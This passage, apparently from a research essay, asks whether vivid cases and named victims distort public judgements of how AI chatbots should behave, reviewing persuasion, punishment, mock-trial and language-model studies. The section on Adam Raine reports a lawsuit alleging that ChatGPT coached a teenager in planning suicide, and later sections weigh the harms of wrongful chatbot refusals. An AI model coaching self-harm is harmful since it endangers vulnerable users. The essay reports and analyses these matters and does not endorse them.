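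A company could try something similar by showing respondents their verdicts on the named child and on the two expected injuries, and asking which they would change. It could then repeat the plain case with 20 or 200 expected injuries. If respondents kept their verdict on the child and became stricter as the number rose, that would suggest the vivid case was closer to their considered view. If they wanted the same rule for 2 injuries as for 200, the vivid case would have changed their verdict without making them more sensitive to the number of injuries.

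## Whether vivid detail changes judgements of conduct as well as gifts

The experiments on gifts leave open whether vivid detail also changes people's judgements of how a person or an AI system should behave. Research on persuasion is more relevant to this question because it tests whether vivid descriptions change people's opinions. Research on punishment and mock trials is more relevant still, because participants judge people accused of wrongdoing.

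### The search for a vividness effect

In 1980 Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information sways people's judgements more than dull information because it comes to mind more easily. Two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Taylor and Thompson thought the results were mixed mainly because researchers had made information vivid in so many different ways.

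Two experiments that Taylor later helped run suggest why people believe in the vividness effect anyway. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes more than the dull ones did. If the same is true of cases about AI systems, a company could not rely on respondents to say whether a vivid case had swayed them, because they might report an influence it never had.

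Vividness can make a message less persuasive. In a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, 171 students heard a recorded editorial in either concrete or abstract language. Those who heard the concrete version agreed with it less (d = −0.46). Frey and Eagly suggested that the vivid material had distracted listeners from the main point.

This explanation led other researchers to distinguish between vividness in a message's central point and vividness in its side details. In the chatbot case, describing what the overdose did to the seven-year-old would make the central point vivid, while describing the toys in her bedroom would not. Vivid side details should draw attention away from the harm and reduce its influence. Blondé and Girandola tested this idea across 31 experiments and found little difference. Messages with a vivid central point had an effect on attitudes only about 0.09 larger,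 with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.39. This interval doesn't rule out a sizeable difference, so the idea could still be right.

### How much vividness changes opinions

Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 people, most of them students. Vivid messages were more persuasive on average, with an effect of d = 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on what people said they intended to do. These averages depend heavily on a few extreme results, such as one experiment in which a personal testimonial beat statistics by d = 2.22. Without these outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

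Even those figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages behind it, which removed some of the studies most likely to have found no effect. Their plots of effect size against precision were also lopsided, which can be a sign of publication bias. A test for this lopsidedness fell just short of significance for both outcomes. Blondé and Girandola concluded that publication bias was unlikely, but I think results so close to significance are a reason for caution.

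The effect was larger in experiments where people remembered more of the message or had more positive thoughts about it, although those comparisons used eight experiments or fewer. It was also larger for positive topics, such as products for sale, than for negative ones, such as testing for HIV. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an average d of about 0.15 for the 15 experiments that measured attitudes on negative topics. An injured child is a negative topic, so this may be a better guide to the chatbot case than the overall average. An effect of that size would raise support for refusing to answer from 48% to about 54%.

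But nearly all of these experiments concerned advertising or health. Participants said what they thought of a product or a habit such as smoking, and hardly any had to decide whether somebody had acted wrongly.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices that the writer of a persuasive message can make, covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. The median of the 30 average effects was r = .10, or a d of about 0.20, which gives a wider context for the effects of vividness.

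They also calculated prediction intervals. A 95% confidence interval shows where the average effect probably lies, while a 95% prediction interval shows where the result of a new study would probably fall. The average can be clearly above zero even though many individual studies will find the opposite. In the table, a positive figure means that the first option was more persuasive:

| Comparison | Average r | 95% prediction interval |
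|---|---|---|
| Vivid or dull message | .15 | −.17 to .44 |
| Narrative or non-narrative message | .07 | −.11 to .24 |
| Text with or without a picture | .06 | −.24 to .34 |
| Identified or unidentified victim | .05 | −.17 to .27 |
| Statistical or narrative evidence | .04 | −.31 to .39 |

The vividness figures use Blondé and Girandola's data and the victim figures use Lee and Feeley's, so the averages do not independently confirm the earlier results. The intervals do add information about how much the effects could vary. If 48% of respondents would want the chatbot to refuse after reading a plain case, the interval for vividness is consistent with anywhere from about 35% to 82% wanting it to refuse after reading a vivid version.

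Specifying the conditions, for example by looking only at appeals about children, rarely narrows this range enough to predict the direction of the effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated intervals wherever at least ten studies shared a condition. Of the 93 intervals for a single condition, 90 included both positive and negative values, as did 211 of the 214 for combinations of two. A company therefore can't look up whether vivid detail will strengthen or weaken verdicts on its own kind of case.

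These small averages measure the difference between two versions of a message, so they do not show that messages have little influence. A plain account of a child's overdose might persuade almost as many respondents as a vivid one. The comparison would then show little effect of vividness, even if both accounts had changed many people's minds.

### When a story outweighs a statistic

A company that compares a named child with a risk of one in 500,000 is comparing an anecdote with a statistic. Freling, Yang and colleagues analysed 61 papers on which of the two persuades people more in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (2020). Anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the outcome affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when engagement was low, as with minor threats,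 issues unrelated to health and outcomes that affected other people.

This could explain why the overall average difference between statistics and stories is close to zero. It also suggests that the same style of case-writing would have different effects on different cases within one study. A story about an injured child might outweigh the figures in a case about drug doses. If the case is about whether a chatbot should advise a mobile game company on selling user data, respondents might give more weight to a figure than to a story about one player.

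The drug-dose case, however, fits each description only in part. It concerns health and a serious threat, which should favour the story, but most respondents would be judging a danger to somebody else's child, which should favour the statistic. Freling and colleagues' results do not show which would matter more.

### Punishing an identified offender

In experiments on punishment, participants give something closer to a verdict. Small and Loewenstein found that people punished identified wrongdoers more severely, even when identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. Blanke and Twardawski describe the game in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. Players could share money with their group, which benefited everyone, or keep it. Those who had shared could then spend some of their own money to punish a player who had not. People who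 punished an identified player more also reported more anger, which statistically accounted for the difference.

Small and Loewenstein concluded that identifying a person strengthens whatever others already feel about them, increasing sympathy for victims and anger towards wrongdoers. If they are right, a vivid case could push a verdict in either direction, depending on whom it describes.

But later studies often found the opposite. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov expected people to punish identified offenders more severely, but in their 2009 experiment people punished them less. Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues found the same for minor offences such as littering and breach of contract. In a 2019 study of alleged sexual harassment, Netta Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir found that when the accused was identified, people viewed them more favourably and were less willing to support disciplinary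 action or criminal charges.

Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the results depend on who punishes. The players in Small and Loewenstein's game had lost money because of the person they punished. People in the later studies were bystanders, who may find it easier to understand an offender's reasons when the offender is a particular person. A 2011 study by Tehila Kogut fits this account. People wanted to punish an identified offender more when Kogut asked them to take the victim's perspective and less when she asked them to take the offender's. In a second experiment, in which she did not ask them to take either perspective, people were also more lenient towards an identified offender.

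The explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in more than the punisher's role. For example, Small and Loewenstein's players risked their own money, while participants in other studies only read about an offence. Blanke and Twardawski designed an experiment to vary both the punisher's role and the offender's identity. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews research plans, accepted their plan in 2024, before they had collected any data.

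Respondents who judge an AI system are usually bystanders, so the later studies are more relevant to them than the original game. Those studies also show that naming a person does not simply make a case seem more serious. Suppose a named father asks the chatbot about a dose, ignores its warning and harms his daughter. His name might make respondents more forgiving of him, and her name might make them more concerned about the injury. An elicitation study that added both names at once could not separate the two effects.

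### Gruesome evidence in mock trials

Mock trials resemble case-based elicitation most closely, because participants read about a particular case and decide whether the defendant is guilty. Researchers have often tested whether gruesome evidence, such as photographs of a murder victim's wounds, changes the verdict. A more gruesome photograph is not usually stronger evidence that the defendant committed the crime. American courts can exclude evidence if they think its emotional effect would outweigh its relevance.

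Mock trials are a good test of distortion because jurors are supposed to decide on the evidence, and most seem to accept that standard. In an Australian experiment with 108 school teachers, 86% said they had not relied on emotion when deciding whether the defendant was guilty. If the gruesomeness of a photograph influences people's verdicts, it probably does so against their own view of what should count.

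A 2018 meta-analysis by Rebecca Grady and colleagues found that vivid detail also changes judgements of conduct. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reports that guilty verdicts in the analysis were more common after gruesome photographs than after neutral ones, although the effect was small. The difference was larger when the comparison group saw no photographs.

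In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) gave 102 Australian students a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The conviction rates were 41%, 38% and 9%, so almost all of the difference came from having photographs rather than from their being gruesome. Each group had only 34 people, and the rates represent 14, 13 and 3 convictions, so the true gap between photographs and no photographs could be much smaller.

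The comparison with no photographs is also harder to interpret. Photographs can contain information, or make a prosecution case seem better documented, and a juror might reasonably take either into account. Jessica Salerno avoided this problem in two experiments published in 2017, with 193 and 354 people recruited online. She showed some participants gruesome photographs in colour and others the same photographs in black and white. Colour photographs led to more guilty verdicts, and the increase was linked to greater disgust. This is some of the best evidence that vividness itself can change a verdict, since both versions showed the same injuries.

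However, most cases about AI systems consist of text, and gruesome wording seems to have much less effect than gruesome pictures. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty also varied whether the written evidence described the victim's wounds in detail, and this changed neither the jurors' emotions nor the conviction rate. In *Gruesome evidence*, a thesis that varied the photographs and the wording of a murder trial separately, participants noticed when the wording was more gruesome but did not feel worse or think the defendant more likely to be guilty. Gruesome photographs increased both their negative emotions and their ratings of guilt, regardless of the wording.

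However, *The influence of gruesome evidence on juror emotion and decision making*, a thesis based on four mock-trial studies, concludes that gruesome verbal descriptions may push jurors towards conviction, especially when the rest of the evidence is weak. This may be because jurors with little else to go on rely more on their feelings. If the same is true of judgements about AI systems, vivid wording would have most influence in cases where respondents are unsure what the system should do, and those are the cases companies have most reason to ask the public about.

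### Feelings that change verdicts and feelings that do not

Stronger feelings do not always lead to different verdicts. Van Doorn and colleagues report that in Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, gruesome photographs aroused more disgust than neutral ones but led to almost the same conviction rate. Similarly, Moche and colleagues found that identifying victims changed donors' feelings but not their gifts.

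Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments that tested whether emotions explain the effect of gruesome evidence on verdicts. Disgust explained the effect in three of the six experiments that examined it, including both of Salerno's. Sadness explained it in two of six, and fear in one of six. The results for anger depended on its target. In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, anger at the defendant helped explain the verdicts, but anger about the crime did not.

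Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that disgust is the main cause, partly because the three experiments that found a role for it were of higher quality than the three that did not. I think this conclusion is reasonable but not secure. Most of the nine experiments had fewer than 50 people per group, and most measured each emotion with a single question. People who already believed the defendant was guilty might also have reported more disgust as a result, so the statistical link does not prove that the disgust came first.

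None of the experiments found that sympathy or compassion explained the verdicts. This is a problem for predicting judgements of conduct from research on charity, which mostly explains larger gifts by sympathy or distress. If verdicts change mainly because of disgust, a photograph of an injury could have a large effect on them while a name and a friendly portrait had none. A company should then worry more about whether a case shows or describes something revolting than about whether it names a child.

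Photographs of victims also affect verdicts unevenly. In *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs*, photographs of a woman's body led White participants to convict more often when she was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. The increase was linked to emotions that condemn another person. When participants saw photographs of the victim alive as well as dead, emotions about her suffering raised convictions only if she was White. This goes further than the finding that donors gave less to Russian children, because the victim's race affected how participants treated the defendant. Few respondents would want an AI system's rules to depend on the victim's race.

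Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers, and they usually decide alone. Van Doorn and colleagues think the experiments may therefore underestimate the emotional effect of evidence in real trials, though they note that discussion among jurors could reduce that effect. This artificiality is less of a drawback for case-based elicitation, because people who rate a chatbot's answers in a survey also work alone on a described case, without seeing anyone suffer the consequences.

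### Statements from victims

A victim impact statement describes how a crime affected the victim or their family. It makes the harm more vivid, but the court can also learn from it how serious the harm was. A judge who passes a longer sentence after hearing one might therefore be responding to relevant facts. However, a statement about suffering gives a jury little reason to think that a particular defendant was responsible.

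*The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions* reviewed 31 experiments and five studies of criminal case files, and concluded that it was too early to say whether the statements have a systematic effect. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* reports that, among those experiments, the statements led to harsher sentences in five of the seven on sentencing, but made a death sentence more likely in only seven of the 24 on capital punishment. Only three experiments looked at guilt.

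A count like this does not measure the size of the effect. Some of the 17 capital punishment experiments that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. Still, the pattern suggests that vivid detail may affect decisions on a scale more than decisions between two options. A juror can easily add a year to a prison sentence, but has to change sides to choose death instead of life. If so, a vivid case might change how harmful respondents rate an answer more often than it changes whether they want the chatbot to give it. But the two groups of experiments also differed in the seriousness of the crimes and the punishments, and a juror who already favoured death for a terrible murder had no harsher option to choose.

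### Abstract and concrete questions about responsibility

Philosophers have found a much larger gap between what people say about a principle and what they say about a case. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked people to imagine a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens, including human decisions. When asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86% said no. Other participants read about Bill, a man in the same universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

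Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill had distorted people's judgement. To test this, they compared two concrete crimes in the determined universe. Only 23% of participants held a man fully responsible for cheating on his taxes, while 64% did so for rape. Both men's actions were equally determined, so Nichols and Knobe took the difference as support for their suspicion. They think the answer to the abstract question may be closer to what people really believe about responsibility.

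Adam Feltz and Florian Cova later combined the results of many such experiments in *Moral responsibility and free will* (2014) and found that emotional reactions had little influence on these judgements. The large difference between the tax cheat and the rapist was therefore not typical. Early experiments on identified victims similarly reported larger effects than later ones.

If feelings explain so little, most of the gap between answers to the abstract question and to the story about Bill must have another cause. People may not see what the principle implies until they apply it to someone, or they may understand "fully morally responsible" differently when there is a person to hold responsible. People could likewise endorse a rule that a chatbot should never discuss drug doses, then approve when it discusses one with a worried parent. Even a plain description of the parent could produce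 this disagreement, so a company that blamed vivid detail could be wrong.

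## How identified victims affect public judgement of AI harms

Few experiments on vivid cases involve AI. In the closest one, people read about victims of AI systems, but it measured how worried readers became, not how they thought the systems should behave.

### One victim or a statistic

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, the researchers wrote one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. They drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to keep features such as length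 and tone consistent, which made the comparison fairer than the one between Rokia and millions of hungry people.

Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more (b = −.06, p = .016; the sign is negative because the analysis gave the statistical version the higher code).

Ward and colleagues do not state the length of the rating scale in their post. A difference of 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range on a five-point scale and 1% on a seven-point scale. The same difference would result if six in every hundred readers moved up one point and the rest did not change. With 1,794 people in two roughly equal groups, the p value implies a d of about 0.11, or less if the analysis adjusted for how concerned people were beforehand. Lee and Feeley's average for charitable giving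 was about 0.10.

Participants also rated how vivid the story was and how controllable the risk seemed. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is linked to a third measure, linked 0.04 of the 0.06-point difference to vividness and almost none to control. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant (p = .422), and Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness fully explains the effect. That conclusion is too strong, because the remainder is a third of the effect and the experiment was too small to distinguish it from zero. The analysis also can't show whether vividness caused the concern or concern made the stories seem vivid.

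The post's text says that people found the stories about single victims more vivid, but a figure caption says they found them less vivid. The caption is probably wrong. If it were right, the reported result would mean that vivid stories made people less concerned, which would undermine the post's advice to make AI risks vivid.

The most compelling story had an identified victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was set in the future, whereas the other stories came from news reports. This hints that even an invented victim can affect readers. But a nerve agent is frightening whoever it kills, so the weapon may have mattered more than the victim.

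### From concern to a verdict

Someone can worry more about harmful chatbots without wanting them to refuse more questions. They might prefer age checks, longer answers with clearer warnings, or a law that makes companies pay for injuries. They might also want no change, if they think the alternatives are worse. A parent can worry about wrong answers on drug doses and still want the chatbot to answer at night, when no pharmacist is available. People can answer questions about how concerned they are without considering what they would lose if the chatbot refused.

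*The As-If Machine* (2026) shows that feelings about a risk can be only loosely tied to views about policy. It reports two studies, one about science funding (1,007 people) and one about satellites (894 people), that compared ordinary written scenarios with AI-generated stories personalised to the reader. The personalised stories made the risk feel closer than the ordinary scenarios did, by a similar amount in both studies (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Yet they shifted policy attitudes by only 0.16 standard deviations in the first study, a barely significant effect, and by 0.54 in the second.

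These effects are larger than the one Ward and colleagues found, but they come from personalised stories, which describe the reader, rather than a named stranger, as the person in danger. Readers may also learn something new from these stories about how a policy would affect them. Two stories can make a risk feel equally close and still differ greatly in how much they change people's views on what to do about it. A company that elicits values through cases therefore could not calculate from a measured rise in concern how many verdicts would change.

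Other recent research asks people to judge AI conduct but doesn't test the effect of identifying a victim. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money. They blamed the system more than the user, and thought it had done more to cause the losses and was better placed to foresee them. Every participant read the same scenario, and none read a version in which a particular pensioner lost her savings, so the experiment can't show whether identifying a victim would have changed how they assigned blame.

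*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asks mock jurors to divide the fault for a harm, first when they can assign some of it to the AI system and then when they can't. Removing that option matters because people who blame a machine don't automatically blame its makers. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, participants read about AI failures that had made the news. They judged the AI's behaviour to be more wrong when it involved a moral violation, but did not judge its programmers, its users or the organisation behind it more harshly. If a vivid victim makes people angrier, their anger could therefore be directed at the AI system without making them want the company to change its rules.

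No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the description of a victim and then asked people how an AI system should behave. Researchers have raised the question of distortion but not answered it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), on the public's wish to punish AI systems, asks whether people's satisfaction with a punishment would reflect their considered judgement or an impulse, and calls for experiments to find out. For now, any estimate of how a named victim affects verdicts about AI has to rely on indirect evidence from donations, mock trials and the small change in concern.

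### Whether a dramatic harm crowds out others

A vivid harm could also distort a verdict by making people forget other harms. In public debate about AI, some critics of warnings about human extinction argue that speculative catastrophes draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

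As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This would be evidence that the headlines distracted people from those harms, but the result fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests (p = .051). The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which chance could easily explain.

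The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few striking differences will appear by chance. Their conclusion that they found no consistent distraction is fair. Participants also saw immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This result is more reassuring about dramatic warnings than about vivid cases. An article about human extinction is dramatic, but it describes deaths on a vast scale rather than an identified victim. The questionnaire also reminded participants of the immediate harms by asking about them. In the chatbot case, respondents might read about the injured seven-year-old and never be asked about families who need to know a safe dose. People can rate two harms as very serious without choosing between them, but a rule that prevents one harm may cause the other.

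Stories can widen the range of harms that people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who worked with stories named a more varied set of harms than a control group did. Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more categories, was 2.3 in the control group and 2.9 and 3.7 in the two story groups. But the categories were mostly harms from using AI, such as stereotyping and health misinformation. A longer list of those harms could make respondents more cautious without reminding them of what people could lose through that caution.

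### Adam Raine and OpenAI's estimate

Public debate about chatbots and suicide provides a real example of the contrast between one identified person and a statistic. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

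Two months after the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) notes that ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that small differences in measurement could change the figure considerably.

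The stories about suicide did get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found almost no search interest in "AI regulation" until the press reported on these deaths in late August 2025, despite years of prominent warnings about extinction.

They think the availability heuristic also led people to overestimate how common deaths like Raine's are. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and those about extinction had the least. Since a message about children in general can do well, some of the reaction to Raine may have been due to his age.

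California passed two laws on chatbots after Raine's death. The first, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and lets families sue companies that do not comply. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the bill met opposition at first but gained a lot of support after Raine's death. It passed the state Senate by 33 votes to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1. *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* (Strong, 2026) links the second law, passed in September 2026, to Raine by name.

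Legislators voted on SB 243 before OpenAI published its figure of 1.2 million, so the law's passage cannot show that one named boy moved them when the statistic did not. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), legislators proposed the bill on 30 January 2025, almost seven months before the Raines sued, and it became law on 13 October, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimate. Legislators had heard about another identified victim, Sewell Setzer, who died at 14 after forming a relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, testified for the bill at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

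A more basic problem is that the lawsuit and the estimate contained different information. The lawsuit made specific allegations about how ChatGPT had behaved. On the day the Raines filed it, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. That information is relevant to regulating chatbots whether or not the victim is identified. OpenAI's estimate counts people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT. It does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped, or how many would have felt the same without it.

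Someone who became stricter about chatbots after reading about Raine may therefore have been moved by his name and photograph, by his age, or by evidence of a fault in the product. Only the first would clearly be distortion. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give all participants the same facts about the chatbot's behaviour but identify the boy to only half the group. Even then, people might on reflection be glad that his story had made them look at a problem they had been ignoring.

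### The harms of caution

A newspaper may be able to name the victim of a chatbot's dangerous answer, but when a chatbot wrongly refuses a question, the person who asked may never learn how a good answer would have helped them. As in the cases Hare considers, there may be no fact about which people would have been better off if it had answered.

California's debate had this imbalance. A second bill, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, named three teenagers who had died after confiding in AI. According to Newsday, the technology industry replied that such a broad ban would also take away useful tools, such as AI tutors and programs that could detect early signs of dyslexia. Opponents could describe the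 children who would lose those tools only as a group. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the side with named victims does not always win.

The industry also had money at stake, and the size of a harm that is hard to see has to be estimated, not assumed to be large. The estimate depends partly on how often a cautious system would intervene by mistake. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of dangerous conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 would show such signs if OpenAI's estimate is right. The detector would flag 1,350 of them along with nearly 10,000 other people, so about seven in every eight alarms would be false.

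How much harm those alarms do depends on the chatbot's response. A helpline number is a minor nuisance to a nurse who asks about overdoses, but a refusal could keep her from information she needs. A refusal could also harm some of the people the detector identified correctly, if the conversation was their only help. Experts do not always agree on the right response. Clinicians who rated answers in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Members of the public who see only the case that ended in a death have less information than experts for judging how a chatbot should respond.

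### Five harms against twenty

A made-up example shows how much extra weight a named victim would need to change a verdict. Suppose a permissive rule for a chatbot leads to 5 serious injuries a year from dangerous answers. A cautious rule prevents those but leads to 20 equally serious injuries a year among people who do not get the help they need. Someone who counts every injury equally will choose the permissive rule.

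Now suppose a study describes the injuries from dangerous answers through a named child and gives the others only as a number. If respondents multiply the first kind of injury by some weight w, the permissive rule seems to cost 5w and the cautious rule 20. The verdict flips when 5w is greater than 20, so w has to be more than 4. In general, the weight has to exceed the ratio of the two numbers:

| Injuries under the permissive rule | Injuries under the cautious rule | Verdict flips when the weight exceeds |
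|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 |

In the experiments by Small and colleagues, people who read an appeal with no lesson or priming gave Rokia a little over twice as much as they gave to statistical victims. A weight of 2 would change the verdict in the first two rows of the table but not in the others, and a weight of 1.1 would change none. The effect is therefore most likely to change the verdict when the two rules do about equal harm, which is also when choosing the wrong one adds the least harm.

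The ratio between gifts doesn't measure the moral weight donors gave each victim. Donors gave about twice as much when told about one girl, Rokia, as when told about millions of people, so a ratio per victim would run into the millions, and nobody thinks donors valued her life that much more than anyone else's. The amounts also reflect how much money people had with them and what they thought a few dollars could do. The larger replications found little or no difference between the gifts, which would put the ratio close to 1.

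An average weight can also mislead a company that follows the majority. Suppose 60% of respondents give the named kind of injury a weight of 5 and the other 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 3.4, too low to change the verdict in the original example, even though 60% of respondents would choose the cautious rule.

The calculation assumes that the named child adds weight to all five injuries from dangerous answers. Respondents might instead give extra weight to that child alone and count the other four normally. The harm from the permissive rule would then seem to be w + 4, and w would have to exceed 16 to reverse the verdict. The first assumption is more accurate if people treat the child as an example of what all five suffered rather than as one victim among five. The gift experiments did not test this, because donors to Rokia were helping only her.

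It also assumes that respondents take all 20 other injuries into account. If the case mentions only the child, they have to think of the others themselves. A respondent who gives the child's kind of injury a weight of 2 will choose the cautious rule if they think of fewer than 10 of the 20, and one who gives it no extra weight will choose it if they think of fewer than 5.

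## How language models that write or judge cases weigh named victims

A language model can influence what a company learns from cases even when every respondent is a person. If a model writes the versions of the drug-dose case, as GPT-4 did with Feng and colleagues' legal questions, it determines how much respondents read about the injured child. The company might also use a model to summarise respondents' reasons, or to predict verdicts on cases it has no time to put to people. If that model responds more strongly to a named child than to a number, the company could overestimate how much the public cares about the child.

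### Five dollars for one child or for millions

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 models from nine companies for the identifiable victim effect. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable trials, and several replicated work by Small and colleagues. A typical prompt gave the model an imaginary $5 and one of the two appeals from that work, either for a named child such as Rokia or for millions of hungry people, and asked how many whole dollars it would donate.

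In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the millions, a d of 0.223. This is nearly the same as the human average for a single identified victim, a correlation of .10, which is equivalent to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan describes the models' effect as about twice the human one, but that compares a d with a correlation. A later reanalysis put the human effect close to zero.

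The differences between models are much larger than the average effect. Eight of the 16 gave significantly more to the named child and two gave significantly less. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
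| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Raiyan suggests that training a model to give answers people like also makes it respond more to a victim's story. The main evidence comes from LLaMA 3 70B, which Meta released both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow instructions. The effect size (d) was 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the tuned one. The difference in dollars hardly changed, since the base model gave the named child 86 cents more and the tuned model gave 99 cents more. The effect size therefore rose mainly because the tuned model's gifts varied less. Raiyan also acknowledges that the two versions may differ in more than whether they were trained to give answers people like.

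Raiyan links the reverse effect to models specialised in reasoning, but labels only one of the 16, DeepSeek-R1, as a reasoning model. Raiyan lists GPT-5.2, which had the strongest reverse effect, as a flagship model.

Some of the most extreme results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0, GPT-5.2 gave slightly more to the named child ($4.20 versus $3.80), but at 0.7 it gave the child less ($3.00 versus $4.00). GPT-OSS-120B changed in the opposite direction, from giving the child 40 cents less at 0 to giving $2.20 more at 0.7. A company that used either model to predict verdicts could reverse the apparent effect of naming a victim by changing the temperature, which has nothing to do with anyone's values.

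The large number of trials makes these results look firmer than they are. Each appeal had five versions, and Raiyan ran each version repeatedly. At each temperature, nearly all the models' average gifts are exact multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if a model gave the same whole-dollar answer every time it read the same version. If so, 50 trials provide little more information than five would, and the differences between individual models are much less certain than their p values suggest.

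The headline effect of 0.223 is uncertain too. Judging by the published test statistics, it comes from only about half of the first experiment's 3,726 trials. A breakdown of all the trials gives a d of 0.24 at temperature 0 and 0.10 at temperature 0.7, for a trial-weighted average of about 0.13.

However, the $5 limit may have hidden part of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller instruction-tuned LLaMA model gave $5 every time, and without them the average effect rises to 0.265. Three other models gave $5 to every named child, so they could not have shown a larger preference for the child.

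Raiyan ran the trials in March and April 2026, and companies have since replaced several of the models. Newer models may not be less sensitive to how a case is presented. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of consumer choices, found that larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently less sensitive to context. Among Google's Gemma models, the 27-billion-parameter version was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion-parameter one.

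### A name, a story and a crowd

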